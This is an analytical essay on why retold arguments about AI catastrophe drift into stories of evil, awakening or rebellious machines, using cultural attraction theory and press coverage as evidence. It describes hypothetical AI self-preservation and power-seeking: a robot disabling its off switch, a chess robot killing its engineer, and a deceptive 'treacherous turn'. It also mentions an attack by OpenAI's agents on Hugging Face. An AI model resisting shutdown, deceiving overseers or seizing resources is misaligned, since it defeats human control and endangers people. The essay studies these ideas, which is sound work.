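# Why Retold AI Risk Arguments Turn into Stories of Evil and Awakening Machines

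## The argument about indifferent goals and the three stories that replace it

Several researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could one day cause a catastrophe, possibly including human extinction. In the best-known version of their case, the indifferent-goal argument, a very capable AI could do great harm while pursuing a goal that takes no account of people. This AI hates nobody and need not be conscious, but in many retellings the danger comes from a machine that turns evil, wakes up, or rises against the people who built it. Cultural attraction theory, an approach from anthropology and cognitive science, is an attempt to explain why retellings of all kinds cluster around certain versions, by looking at the changes people tend to make when they pass something on. Applying it here requires a fairly exact statement of the original argument to compare the retellings with.

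### From a goal to a catastrophe

The argument starts by separating how intelligent a system is from what it is trying to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its standard name, the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's deliberately silly examples are counting the grains of sand on a particular island, calculating digits of pi forever, and making as many paperclips as possible, which became the famous one.

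Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He doesn't deny that moral truths exist, but he argues that a system could lack whatever faculty grasps them and still plan superbly, and that a superb planner is what we should worry about. This is his reply to the objection that a truly rational mind would grasp moral truths and act on them. He grants some small exceptions, since a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, and he says that the thesis is about what is possible, not what is easy to build. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defended what he describes in *General Purpose Intelligence* as a narrower version of the thesis.

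If goals can be anything, prediction looks hopeless. The argument's next step rescues it. Very different final goals make the same few things useful along the way, and these useful things are instrumental goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the case first, with a chess-playing robot as his example. An AI with a harmless goal need not be a harmless AI, as Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, warned, because advanced systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom later sorted the instrumental goals into five groups:

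- staying in existence, since an agent that still exists can go on working for its goal;
- keeping the same final goal, since an agent with a new goal will stop serving the old one;
- becoming better at reasoning;
- getting better technology;
- acquiring resources such as energy, matter and computing power.

None of the five is certain in every case. A system with strong rivals, or one without the technology to use new resources efficiently, might not benefit from acquiring more of them. Omohundro mentions odd goals for which the pattern fails completely, such as switching oneself off.

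The remaining step in the argument is from useful means to harm. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) counted two theses that Bostrom defends openly and a third that he leaves implicit, and remarked that some of the "good tricks" an AI would find on the way to its goal are not benign. People also need the energy, land and matter that an AI could use. Bostrom adds in a footnote that humans are themselves physical resources and might also threaten the system's plans. So the system may harm people as a by-product of taking something they depend on, or as a means to its goal, by removing those who could interfere. It does not value the harm itself in either case.

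Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the shortest example in his 2016 Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* A robot is instructed only to fetch coffee. It can't do that if someone switches it off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, and perhaps to get rid of anyone who might interfere.

Suppose the robot's goal gives a score of 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not, and there is a one in a hundred chance that somebody will switch the robot off on the way. Its expected score is 0.99 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch, so it disables the switch. The robot is indifferent to the owner's alarm and to any injury to whoever is standing next to the switch, because neither affects its score. A hateful robot would need a goal that also gave points for suffering.

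Russell's proposed remedy follows from the same calculation. Because the incentive to resist shutdown comes from the fixed goal, he would instead build machines whose purpose is to satisfy human preferences and which begin uncertain what those preferences are. If a person reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that the machine is about to do something people do not want, so letting the person switch it off serves its purpose.

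Some critics of the argument are sympathetic to it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out a version of the argument and then lists the gaps she sees in it. Her version opens with the premise that superhuman systems would probably be goal-directed, which Bostrom's two theses more or less take for granted. What follows considers only whether people retell the argument accurately, which is a separate question from whether it is sound.

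### The three stories and how to code them

Each of the three stories changes a different part of the argument.

In an evil-machine story, the AI harms people because it hates them or wants to harm them, whereas in the original argument it harms them in pursuit of some other goal.

In an awakening story, the danger begins when the AI becomes conscious or self-aware, whereas the original argument requires only a system that plans well. The newly conscious AI doesn't have to be malicious, since it may be frightened or just confused.

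A rebellion story changes the relation between the AI and its makers. The AI was made to serve, resents it, and rises against them. The coffee robot is still carrying out its makers' order, which is close to the opposite of a revolt, and they matter to its task only because they can switch it off.

The stories combine easily. Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films, becomes self-aware and then turns on humanity. Russell (2019) described Hollywood as preoccupied with a plot in which a humanoid robot "becomes conscious and decides to hate humans", which adds both consciousness and hatred to the original argument. Because a retelling can also change only one point, it makes sense to code the three separately.

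| Point | Kept | Changed | Story if changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Harm is a by-product of another goal, or a means to it | The AI hates people or wants to harm them | Evil-machine |
| Inner life | The danger does not depend on consciousness | The danger begins when the AI becomes conscious or self-aware | Awakening |
| Relation to the makers | The makers are obstacles, resources or irrelevant | The AI resents serving its makers and rises against them | Rebellion |

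A retelling may also omit a point, and an omission should not count as a change. For example, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes an advanced agent that seeks vast resources, including some that people need, to fulfil a seemingly innocuous goal. That summary sentence keeps the motive intact and doesn't mention consciousness or resentment, because neither is part of the argument.

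Press versions are harder to code. In 2014 the American political site Hot Air ran an excerpt about Omohundro's chess robot under the headline *Why there will be a robot uprising*. The text accurately quotes his reasoning that an unplugged robot plays no chess, so preventing the unplugging becomes a subgoal. It adds that a more logical robot is more likely to fight you to the death, which is blunt but still gives logic as the cause. The headline alone counts as changing the robot's relation to its makers, and the text counts as keeping the original motive. A single code for the whole item would hide this difference, so headlines and texts need separate codes.

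Cision's press release about the same research, *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, likens the danger to the plot of a *Terminator* film and then quotes Omohundro on the unplugged robot. A reader who knows the films may supply an awakening and a war, but the text asserts neither. It seems safer to code an allusion as silent and to treat how readers interpret it as a separate question that needs evidence about readers.

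Proponents also often complain about retellings that give the AI a robot body. The table leaves this out because Russell's own example is a robot, so a retelling can include one and still be faithful.

### Early complaints

Proponents anticipated this substitution. Bostrom's 2012 paper opens with a section on avoiding anthropomorphism, which means reading human traits into things that lack them. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk. Old science fiction magazine covers showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, and the artist had given a giant insect the desires of a human male. Bostrom argues that an AI could be less like us than the alien, which would have evolved and so might be expected to care about food and danger.

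In a conversation on "the myth of AI" hosted by the website Edge.org, the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He asked why intelligent robots would want to depose their masters or massacre bystanders, and pointed out that being smart is not the same as wanting something. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of smarter-than-human AI, replied in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). MIRI agreed with Pinker's last point, which restates the orthogonality thesis, but denied that anyone at the institute feared a megalomaniac AI. It gave the example of an AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi, which would turn all available resources into computers and remove people who might stop it.

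Pinker's case shows why the change of motive matters. He found no reason why a machine should crave domination and took that as grounds for calm. This reply works against a story about an evil machine, but not against the argument about indifferent goals, which does not depend on any such craving. It is less clear that Pinker misread anybody. He was writing about "AI dystopias", which could as easily mean films as Bostrom's work, and MIRI itself allowed that some participants may have been answering arguments they had heard elsewhere. Calling his version a distortion would require knowing which argument he was answering.

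*The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, dated 7 August 2016, is probably the most widely cited correction. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It describes a familiar kind of article, illustrated with an armed, evil-looking robot, which suggests that machines will rise up and kill us because they have become conscious, evil or both. According to the list, such articles describe the scenario that AI researchers don't worry about, and contain up to three misconceptions, about consciousness, evil and robots.

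The list's example for consciousness is a driverless car. If one hits you, it makes no difference to you whether being that car feels like anything. The list calls malevolence "another red herring". People do not generally hate ants, but they will destroy an anthill if it is on the site of a hydroelectric dam they are building. These two myths closely match the awakening and evil-machine stories. Rebellion has no entry of its own and appears only in the phrase about robots rising up.

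Armstrong also wrote a list of ten myths, after being quoted in what he called "somewhat misleading articles". The fourth myth is that Terminator robots will be involved. The ninth is that science fiction is useful for understanding the risk, to which he objected that AIs might have no body, emotions or consciousness. In a supplement he added the myth that AIs have to be evil to be dangerous. He wrote that most of the risk comes from AIs that are indifferent or only partially nice, which have some goal to follow and find humanity in the way.

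Such lists are good evidence that proponents met the three stories often enough to be annoyed by them. They don't show how common the stories were or who believed them, because the people who compiled them had a stake in the matter and counted nothing. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, marked several of Armstrong's ten points as straw men. He objected that journalists use a Terminator picture to catch the eye, and that this is no reason to call it a myth. He has a point about the pictures, since an editor can run a metal skull above an accurate article and a reader can see it without concluding that the machine is angry. Loosemore's main complaint, however, was that the indifferent-goal argument itself is incoherent and assumes a trivially stupid AI design.

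Omohundro's recollections have the same weakness. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reports that some audience members stood up, red in the face, and shouted at him, while others objected that he was anthropomorphizing or that his reasoning "only applies to emotional systems". Some listeners seem to have heard a claim about feelings in an argument that contained none. He also says that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the logic and explained it to his friends. An uncle's account of one child is weak evidence, but it counts slightly against the simplest explanation for why the argument changes in retelling, which is that the original is too difficult to repeat.

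### What a faithful version may contain

A frightening retelling can be accurate, because the original argument is frightening and much of the behavior it describes looks villainous from outside. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a chess robot that breaks into computers and robs banks because computing power and money help it play better chess. If the roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, the robot has reason to kill him, since nothing in its goal "gives a negative weight to murder". The paper lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways such systems might take resources from others. A newspaper story about a chess robot killing its engineer is therefore faithful to the argument if the robot kills him to serve its chess goal.

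The original argument also includes deception. The question-and-answer site AISafety.info, in *Is the worry that AI will become malevolent or conscious?*, describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with goals incompatible with ours behaves well for strategic reasons until it sees a chance to seize power. Bostrom makes the same point about his pi calculator, which might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yields the most digits, but would "instantly take a sinister turn" once destroying them yielded more. From the outside, this is hard to distinguish from a revolt or an awakening, because in each case an obedient machine suddenly attacks. But in the indifferent-goal argument the machine keeps the same goal and attacks because its circumstances have changed, whereas in the awakening and rebellion stories it attacks because it has acquired a mind or a grievance.

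Self-awareness needs particular care in coding because the word can mean either knowledge about oneself or consciousness. AISafety.info notes that AI systems may learn more about what they are, who made them and how their makers train them. Researchers worry about this knowledge because a system could hardly plan a deception without it, but it does not imply that the system feels anything. A retelling changes how the argument describes the AI's inner life if it treats consciousness as what makes the AI dangerous, but not if the AI merely "becomes aware" that its makers are testing it.

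Proponents have sometimes used words that invite misreading. Omohundro called his instrumental goals "drives", and Bostrom objected that the term suggests a felt tug that willpower might resist. He pointed out that nearly everyone has instrumental reasons to fill in a tax return, but nobody has a drive to do it. In a March 2008 talk based on his paper about the drives, Omohundro said the chess robot behaves "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" (transcript published as Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). The comparison describes indifference well enough, but many people will hear cruelty in it. Even Russell, in a lecture slide, has the coffee robot reason in the first person that it must disable its switch because it can't fetch coffee if it's dead. A retelling in which the robot "wants to stay alive" takes this language from its source, and should count as changed only if staying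 alive has replaced fetching coffee as what the robot cares about.

Some stories about wicked intentions or conscious machines are not retellings of this argument. When a person uses an AI system to help build a weapon, the malice is the person's own, and the danger is real whatever the system's goals are. The Future of Life Institute, in the same list that dismisses evil machines, puts lethal autonomous weapons among the controversies that deserve attention. There is also a serious literature on machine consciousness, mostly about what people might owe to a machine that could suffer. AISafety.info grants that consciousness may matter morally, though it is not what makes an AI dangerous. A novel about a mistreated conscious robot may be a good treatment of that moral question. A researcher who wanted to code it as a failed account of the coffee robot would first have to show that its author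 was trying to give one.

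## How cultural attraction changes a message

The complaints from Armstrong, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute suggest that people retelling the indifferent-goal argument make the same few mistakes. If they were simply forgetting or garbling parts of the argument, their mistakes should vary widely, and some versions would have the AI harming people out of boredom or because of an arithmetic error. Cultural attraction theory deals with cases where many people, most of whom have never met, change a message in the same direction.

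### Why retelling is mostly rebuilding

The anthropologist Dan Sperber first outlined the theory in a 1984 lecture, using medical epidemiology as his model (Heintz, 2018, *Cultural Attraction Theory*). A doctor explaining an epidemic needs to know what the disease does inside a patient. Sperber argued that anthropologists likewise need to know what people do with an idea when they hear, remember and retell it in order to explain why it spreads.

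On his account, they mostly rebuild it. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a lecturer who misspells a word. A student who merely copied would write down the misspelling and pass it on to anyone who borrowed the notes. But a student who knows the word uses the misspelling only as evidence of which word the lecturer meant, and writes it correctly. Nobody can copy the meaning of a word. A child who hears "what a nice dog" while looking at a terrier has to work out that "dog" covers poodles and doesn't cover cats.

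In Heintz's example, a cook called Christine puts too much salt in her boeuf bourguignon and teaches the recipe to Pierre. Pierre shares the local taste for less salt, so his stew comes out closer to the usual one than hers did. Sperber and his colleagues use this kind of correction to explain why recipes and folk tales can last for generations although hardly anyone reproduces them exactly. A tradition can stay stable even if everyone changes it, as long as the changes converge.

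The same habit of repair could distort an unfamiliar message. Suppose someone hears about Russell's coffee robot for the first time, and every other dangerous machine they have heard of had a grudge. Without being careless or dishonest, they may "correct" the robot by giving it a grudge too, much as the student corrects the spelling. Heintz adds that listeners assume a speaker has something relevant to tell them and look for the interesting point, which is how a bad storyteller can pass on a good tale. A listener who can't see the point of a story about paperclips might therefore supply one.

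Sperber's claim is about proportions, so it allows for some copying. A child learning to tie her shoes does better to imitate the knot than to invent one, and a journalist can quote Bostrom word for word. But Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, argues that people transmit culture chiefly by communicating, arguing and deciding whom to trust, and that these abilities may not exist for faithful copying. Acerbi, a researcher who has worked with both sides of this debate, replies in a blog post that reconstruction has limits, because people can't reconstruct new information they never received. The indifferent-goal argument may be an example, since few people would arrive at the orthogonality thesis by filling in gaps from what they already knew.

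### Attractors and the factors that cause them

A cultural attractor is a version of a message around which retellings cluster because the changes people make tend in its direction. In *Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction*, Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz compare this statistical pattern to life expectancy, which is a useful number but doesn't cause anyone's death. No single article or film can be an attractor. If *The Terminator* influences how people retell the argument, it is a cause, which the theory calls a factor of attraction. These factors include anything in people's minds or surroundings that makes changes tend in one direction.

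Critics have charged that the theory is circular. In this case, it would explain the many evil-machine stories by calling the evil machine an attractor, then cite the many stories as evidence that it is one. Scott-Phillips and colleagues quote the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse, who found "a certain tautology here", and another critic who objected that calling a custom an attractor only restates that people transmit it often.

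Sperber acknowledged in 1996 that to say there is an attractor "is not to give a causal explanation" (quoted in Buskell 2017, *What are cultural attractors?*). The explanation has to come from a factor that researchers can identify without looking at the pattern they want to explain. Scott-Phillips and colleagues compare this with natural selection. "Survival of the fittest" explains nothing until a biologist names a trait and gives an independent reason why it helps in a particular environment.

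Attraction theorists' best example concerns portraits. Psychologists already knew that a face looking straight at you holds your attention better than one looking away. This suggests that where custom leaves painters free to choose, portraits should drift towards sitters who look at the viewer. Morin examined portraits from the European Renaissance and from Korea under the Joseon dynasty, and found a gradual trend towards the direct gaze in both. The prediction could have failed, so the explanation is not circular. Explaining the evil machine by attraction likewise requires evidence about people's minds or surroundings that doesn't come from counting stories about evil machines.

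The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science sorts factors of attraction in three ways:

- Psychological or ecological. Color perception is in the mind. Gravity, which limits how anyone can build a dry stone wall, is outside it.
- General or local. Gravity acts on every wall, but some builders have granite to work with and others have limestone.
- Naturally or culturally produced. The local wild animals are natural, whereas literacy and domesticated animals are partly products of earlier culture.

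These distinctions can combine in different ways. For example, Scott-Phillips and colleagues describe a football team's knowledge of its own weaknesses as both psychological and local. Among the proposed causes of the AI stories, a readiness to see intentions behind harm would be psychological, general and probably natural, while a stock of films about killer robots is ecological and culturally produced. The difference matters for testing because a general feature of the mind should also affect people who have never seen such a film. Most research so far has looked at evolved psychology, but this does not show that the other factors are weaker.

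Buskell distinguishes another kind of factor, the motive for using or passing on a version. His example, taken from Morin, is the Manchu haircut, a shaved head with a tight braid at the back. The Qing dynasty made it compulsory on pain of death, and that threat explains its spread better than any quirk of learning or memory. A newspaper editor who understands the indifferent-goal argument but prints "robot uprising" to attract readers is more like the emperor's subjects than the student correcting a spelling, though the headline would look the same if he had misunderstood the argument.

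### A worked example with invented numbers

Claidière and colleagues show how small changes add up using a table they call an evolutionary causal matrix. The table has one row and one column for each version of something. Each cell gives the average effect that one instance of the row's version has on the number of instances of the column's version at the next step.

In one example of cultural attraction, English speakers at first pronounce the Latin word "data" as "dar-ta". Each use of either pronunciation leads to five more uses of the same one. But each "dar-ta" also leads to four uses of "day-ta", which fits English sounds better, while each "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 uses of "dar-ta". If one in a thousand utterances is "day-ta" at the start, the population settles within forty steps at 86% "day-ta" and 14% "dar-ta". Both pronunciations reproduce themselves equally well, so "day-ta" becomes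 more common only because "dar-ta" leads to "day-ta" far more often than the reverse.

Their cells hold effects on absolute numbers, which can be larger than 1 or negative. When every telling leads to exactly one retelling, the cells become probabilities and each row adds up to 1. The table below shows such a case for the AI argument. **The numbers are invented for illustration.** The table leaves out rebellion stories and mixtures for brevity.

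| Version heard | Next telling is indifferent | Next telling is evil-machine | Next telling is awakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Evil-machine | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Awakening | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

Let *d* be the chance that a person who hears the indifferent version tells a different one, here 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. Let *r* be the chance that a person who hears either of the other versions restores the indifferent one, here 0.05. If the indifferent version has a share *x* of all tellings, then *xd* leaves it at each step and (1 − *x*)*r* returns. The share stops changing when the two are equal, which gives

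*x* = *r* / (*d* + *r*) = 0.05 / 0.35 = 1/7,

or about 14%. Evil-machine stories end up with 52% and awakening stories with 33%.

The approach to that mixture is fast. After *n* retellings of an indifferent original, the expected share of indifferent versions is

1/7 + (6/7)(0.65)^*n*,

where 0.65 is 1 − *d* − *r*, the fraction of the remaining gap that survives each retelling. The share falls to 70% after one retelling, to about half after two and to 24% after five. This happens although most people who hear the indifferent version repeat it correctly. If the chain starts instead with nothing but evil-machine stories, the indifferent share rises from zero to 13% after five retellings and then levels off at the same 1/7. The starting point affects how long the population takes to get there but has no effect on where it ends up.

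Under these assumptions, a flawless original only delays the fall to the long-run share, which depends on the ratio of *r* to *d*. Halving *d* to 0.15, perhaps by writing a clearer original, would lift that share from 14% to 25%. Raising *r* from 0.05 to 0.20, or cutting *d* to a quarter of its starting value, would lift it to 40%. The lists of myths compiled by Armstrong and the Future of Life Institute are attempts to raise *r*, since they address people who have already heard the wrong version.

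The example simplifies real retelling by assuming that people hear one version, respond only to that version, and never change how they respond. It also treats what people believe and what they tell others as the same thing. Claidière and colleagues separate the two in a matrix for a folk tale, in which each person who knows the tale tells it to six listeners on average and each listener needs to hear it about five times to remember it properly. A matrix for newspapers would need at least that much detail to represent an editor whose own understanding is more accurate than the headline he prints.

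The example also illustrates Buskell's main criticism, that attraction theorists use "attractor" for four different things. They use it when individuals change versions in a patterned way, when versions cluster around a point, when a version's share increases, or when the shares settle at an equilibrium. Claidière and colleagues define an attractor as a type whose relative frequency tends to increase. By that definition, the evil machine is an attractor if everyone starts with the indifferent version, because its share rises from zero to 52%. It is not an attractor if everyone starts with the evil machine, because its share falls from 100% to 52%, even though the people retelling the story behave the same way in both cases.

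Claidière and colleagues accept that the same type can be an attractor in one population and not in another, so they might not see this as a problem. But it is a good reason to report the rates at which people turn one version into another, because those rates mean the same thing whatever mix of versions the population starts with.

Buskell makes the point more forcefully with a 2007 model by Claidière and Sperber, in which each new generation learns from the previous one how many cigarettes to smoke a day, from none to thirty. Learners tend to shift the number they learn towards five or twenty-five. They also prefer to learn from people who smoke ten, and when that preference is strong enough, the population clusters around ten. An observer who saw only the cluster would misjudge how learners change what they learn.

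### Attraction or selection?

The preference for learning from ten-a-day smokers is an example of cultural selection, in which one existing version spreads over others because people adopt or share it more often. This can happen without anyone changing the message. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that everyone copies perfectly, that 10% of the versions in circulation are evil-machine stories and the rest are indifferent-machine stories, and that people share the evil ones 1.5 times as often. Each round multiplies the ratio of evil to indifferent versions by 1.5. After five rounds, the ratio has risen from 1:9 to about 7.6:9, and evil-machine stories make up 46% of the total.

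Selection can only multiply what somebody has already produced. If there are no evil-machine stories at the start, there will never be any, because 1.5 times zero is zero. If there are some, selection will bring the favored version close to 100% after enough rounds, whereas the matrix settles at a mixture.

In the matrix example, the evil-machine story has a 48% share after five retellings that start entirely from the indifferent version. The share under selection is almost the same, so a researcher who counted the stories only at the end could not tell which process had produced them. Under attraction, the largest change comes first, with the indifferent version losing 30 percentage points in the first retelling and about 5 in the fifth. Under selection, the evil-machine version gains about 4 points in the first round and 10 in the fifth, and its share follows an S-shaped curve over time.

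Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, found a similar contrast when he simulated selection and transformation. Selection also worked faster in large populations, which contain more variants to choose from, while population size made no difference to transformation. But he warns against inferring the process from the shape of the curve, because an S-curve can also appear without selection if some people have stronger biases than others. He also disputes Morin's interpretation of the portraits. Painters may have changed their own style towards the direct gaze, as Morin supposed, but they may also have preferred to copy existing portraits that had it. Because either process could have produced Morin's trend, it is weak evidence for one over the other, though it remains a good answer to the charge of circularity.

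Mesoudi recommends studying the history of particular cases, and his model case of selection is the violin. Over several centuries, its sound holes developed from simple circles into the modern f-shape, which carries sound much better. The changes within each generation were small enough to be accidents of manufacture, and makers copied the instruments that happened to sound good. When two nineteenth-century makers tried to design better violins from scientific principles, theirs sounded worse. The benefit of an f-shaped hole is hard to guess, so the shape had to develop gradually through selection. Anyone, however, can think of an evil robot and add it to a story in a sentence. This makes transformation plausible for AI stories but doesn't show that it happened.

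Better evidence would come from comparing what each writer read with what they then wrote. If the source has an indifferent AI and the article has a malicious one, the writer has transformed the argument. If writers are mostly accurate but readers share the few versions with a malicious AI more often, that is selection. Both can happen together, when retellers produce evil-machine stories and readers share those stories more often. Adding the 1.5-fold sharing advantage to the matrix example raises the proportion of evil-machine stories after five rounds from 48% to 63%.

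Some researchers disagree about whether "attraction or selection" is the right question. Claidière and colleagues treat selection as a special case of attraction in which each type mostly produces more of itself, so nearly all the effects in the matrix lie on its diagonal. Attraction in this extended sense covers all cultural change, as Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) pointed out in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, so it can't be tested against selection.

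*Culture without copying or selection* (Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2021) uses a narrower term, convergent transformation, for cases in which people are more likely to alter some content in one way than in another. The paper distinguishes this from biases that make people more likely to pass on some content than other content. The narrower term is useful for the AI argument because we might find that people don't tend to alter the argument in one particular way.

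Another of Buskell's complaints, made in *Looking for middle ground in cultural attraction theory* (2019), is harder to answer. Buskell wrote that the theory has a broad framework and some well-developed case studies but lacks tools for producing hypotheses of intermediate generality. Scott-Phillips and colleagues more or less embrace this, since they expect different kinds of cultural item to need different explanations, as different diseases do. So cultural attraction theory alone doesn't predict that retelling will turn an indifferent AI into an evil one. Researchers would have to build that prediction from particular factors and then test it.

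### Bloodletting as a standard of evidence

One of the theory's more thorough case studies is about bloodletting. For centuries Western doctors drained blood from patients, which mostly didn't help them and sometimes harmed them. Miton, Claidière and Mercier (2015), in *Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting*, considered three explanations for the practice's popularity. It might have worked, prestigious ancient physicians might have lent it their authority, or something about the human mind might make the idea attractive.

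A survey of eHRAF, an electronic archive of ethnographic reports, found that many unrelated cultures practice bloodletting, for different complaints and in different ways. The authority of Western physicians can't account for all of that. Medical effectiveness can't easily explain it either, since we would expect people everywhere to use an effective treatment for roughly the same illnesses.

The survey rules out some rival explanations but doesn't show how people remember and retell the idea, so the researchers also ran transmission chains, experiments in which each participant retells what the previous one produced. According to Mesoudi's summary, people remembered stories about bloodletting better than equivalent stories about other therapies, and the bloodletting stories lasted longer in the chains. Descriptions of accidental cuts also sometimes turned into stories about bloodletting.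 This change bears most directly on attraction because participants added a therapy that wasn't in what they had heard, which selective sharing can't explain.

The third part of the project was simulation, which Miton lists alongside the survey and the experiments in the summary of a talk. A step like this is necessary because a chain of laboratory participants is very different from a medical tradition, and a model can at least show whether small changes like those observed would add up to the observed pattern.

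Even this evidence leaves room for doubt. Mesoudi points out that most transmission chains can detect only transformation, not selection, because each participant receives a single story and has no others to choose from. A chain in which bloodletting does well therefore can't show that selection was unimportant outside the laboratory. Finding the same practice in different societies is also ambiguous, because people may have arrived at it separately or got it from one another. In another of Mesoudi's simulations, separate groups that always copied the most effective treatment ended up with different treatments, but a small amount of migration brought them all to the same one.

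That question is much harder to answer for AI stories than for bloodletting. Journalists in São Paulo and Seoul have seen the same films, so finding evil machines in both cities' newspapers would reveal little about universal psychology. The bloodletting experiments are easier to adapt. Researchers could replace the story of an accidental cut with an accurate account of an indifferent AI, then test whether people who retell it add hatred or an awakening.

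### An earlier application to technology

In *Fatal attraction*, Blancke, Van Breusegem and colleagues (2015) used attraction theory to try to explain why public opposition to genetically modified (GM) crops stays strong although, in their reading of the research, the crops pose no specific risk to health or the environment. They proposed that ordinary intuitions make people receptive to certain negative pictures of the technology.

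The first factor is essentialism, the sense that every living thing has a hidden core that makes it what it is. People tend to treat DNA as that core. In a 2004 US survey, more than half of respondents did not reject the idea that a tomato with catfish DNA would taste of fish. Blancke and colleagues also point to the feeling that nature has purposes nobody should meddle with, which they connect with the accusation of "playing God" and the nickname "Frankenfood". The remaining factor is disgust, which leads people to see an inserted gene as contamination. Disgust would help explain why people object more to GM food than to other uses of genetic modification.

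The article avoids circularity to some extent, since psychologists had studied essentialism and disgust well before anyone used them to explain opposition to genetically modified food. But it is much weaker evidence of attraction than the work on bloodletting, because it is an opinion article with no new data and doesn't follow any message from one teller to the next. Scott-Phillips and colleagues, who include Blancke, acknowledge that the explanation came after the fact. Much of the article's wording fits selection just as well, as when it describes negative images that "outcompete" the explanations of scientists. Campaigners also made some of those images on purpose, including pictures of tomatoes with fish tails, so their motives explain why the pictures existed, even if intuition may explain why they worked on people.

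The biologist Ivan Couée objected that the article by Blancke and colleagues turned a public debate into a battlefield between rationality and irrationality. In their reply, *The Need to Understand GMO Opposition*, they called this a false dilemma and argued that knowing where people's concerns come from makes conciliation easier. Their original article had conceded that some concerns are legitimate, such as those about the herbicide-resistant weeds that appeared where farmers relied too heavily on a single kind of crop.

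Couée's worry has some force, because people can easily mistake an explanation of why a belief is catchy for a refutation of it. Blancke and colleagues needed separate evidence about the safety of the crops before they could call the popular beliefs mistaken, and there is no comparable agreement about the dangers of advanced AI. A study of retelling doesn't need such agreement. If an article says that Bostrom's AI hates humanity, a reader can check that against Bostrom's text without first deciding whether Bostrom is right.

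## What happened when the press retold AI risk documents

Many press reports can be compared with the documents they retell. Two much-disputed episodes are the open letter that AI researchers signed in January 2015 and the attack that OpenAI's agents made on the website Hugging Face in July 2026. The coding table in the opening section, which covers motive, inner life and relation to the makers, applies to both. Despite proponents' many complaints, the coverage contains surprisingly little about machines hating or awakening.

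### The 2015 open letter

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held a three-day conference on AI safety in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Roughly 70 researchers attended, and the institute invited no reporters. It then published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The letter described progress in fields such as machine learning, briefly mentioned "potential pitfalls", and called for work on "maximizing the societal benefit of AI". One section of a companion document discussed fears about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

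CNET and BBC News both covered the letter, and Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attacked their coverage. According to the magazine, news outlets had turned the letter into a call to protect humanity from machines and rein in AI research. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to both documents, told the magazine that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria in the press and raise nearer-term concerns. He also wanted people to study how to stop systems with "fairly high level goals" from achieving them in ways nobody had anticipated, which is a milder version of the indifferent-goal argument.

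The headlines changed the letter's message. Its signatories wanted more research of a particular kind, so "rein in" nearly reverses their request. But neither headline, as Popular Science describes them, gives the machines a motive, a mind or a grievance. Saying that people need protection from machines doesn't imply that the machines are hostile. All three points are coded as silent.

Some of the change seems to come from which topics reporters chose to cover. They picked superintelligence from a long list, and Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that they wrote about almost nothing else. According to Popular Science, neither CNET nor the BBC quoted anyone who had helped write the letter. Both relied on Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who had warned of human extinction but did not work on AI.

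Popular Science criticized the headlines, describing them as conjuring up androids stomping on human skulls, and imagined a film in which a new Frankenstein's monster attacks the conference. Both images came from the magazine, not the headlines. The magazine also had to correct its own account. It had presented superintelligence as a question for a handful of theorists, but Musk then announced $10 million for research to keep AI beneficial, which the institute would distribute. In an update, the writer admitted having underplayed the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence. His article had understated the letter, whereas the headlines had exaggerated it.

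A year later, the Future of Life Institute objected to two articles in the online magazine Slate. *When AI Journalism Goes Bad* (Conn, 2016) quoted Michael Chorost's discussion of a scenario from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI covers the Earth with some undesirable product, eliminating all biological life. Chorost argued that this could not happen because an AI without feelings would be "unable to want to do anything at all". Conn replied that AlphaGo, a program built to play the board game Go, was programmed to win and had no desire to beat anyone.

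Chorost argued that an AI must have an inner life to be dangerous. This is the change labeled an awakening story in the table, but he made it openly, as an objection to Bostrom. A philosopher can understand Bostrom's argument and still think that wanting requires feeling, but a reader who remembers only Chorost's conclusion may think that Bostrom's AI has to wake up before it becomes dangerous.

In the other Slate article, Adam Elkus accused Stuart Russell of neglecting the question of whose values a machine should follow. Conn pointed to talks in which Russell had raised that question. If Conn is right, Elkus simply misreported Russell's views, and the error had nothing to do with evil, conscious or rebellious machines. Errors like this are weak evidence against the idea that retellings all distort the arguments in the same direction.

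### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

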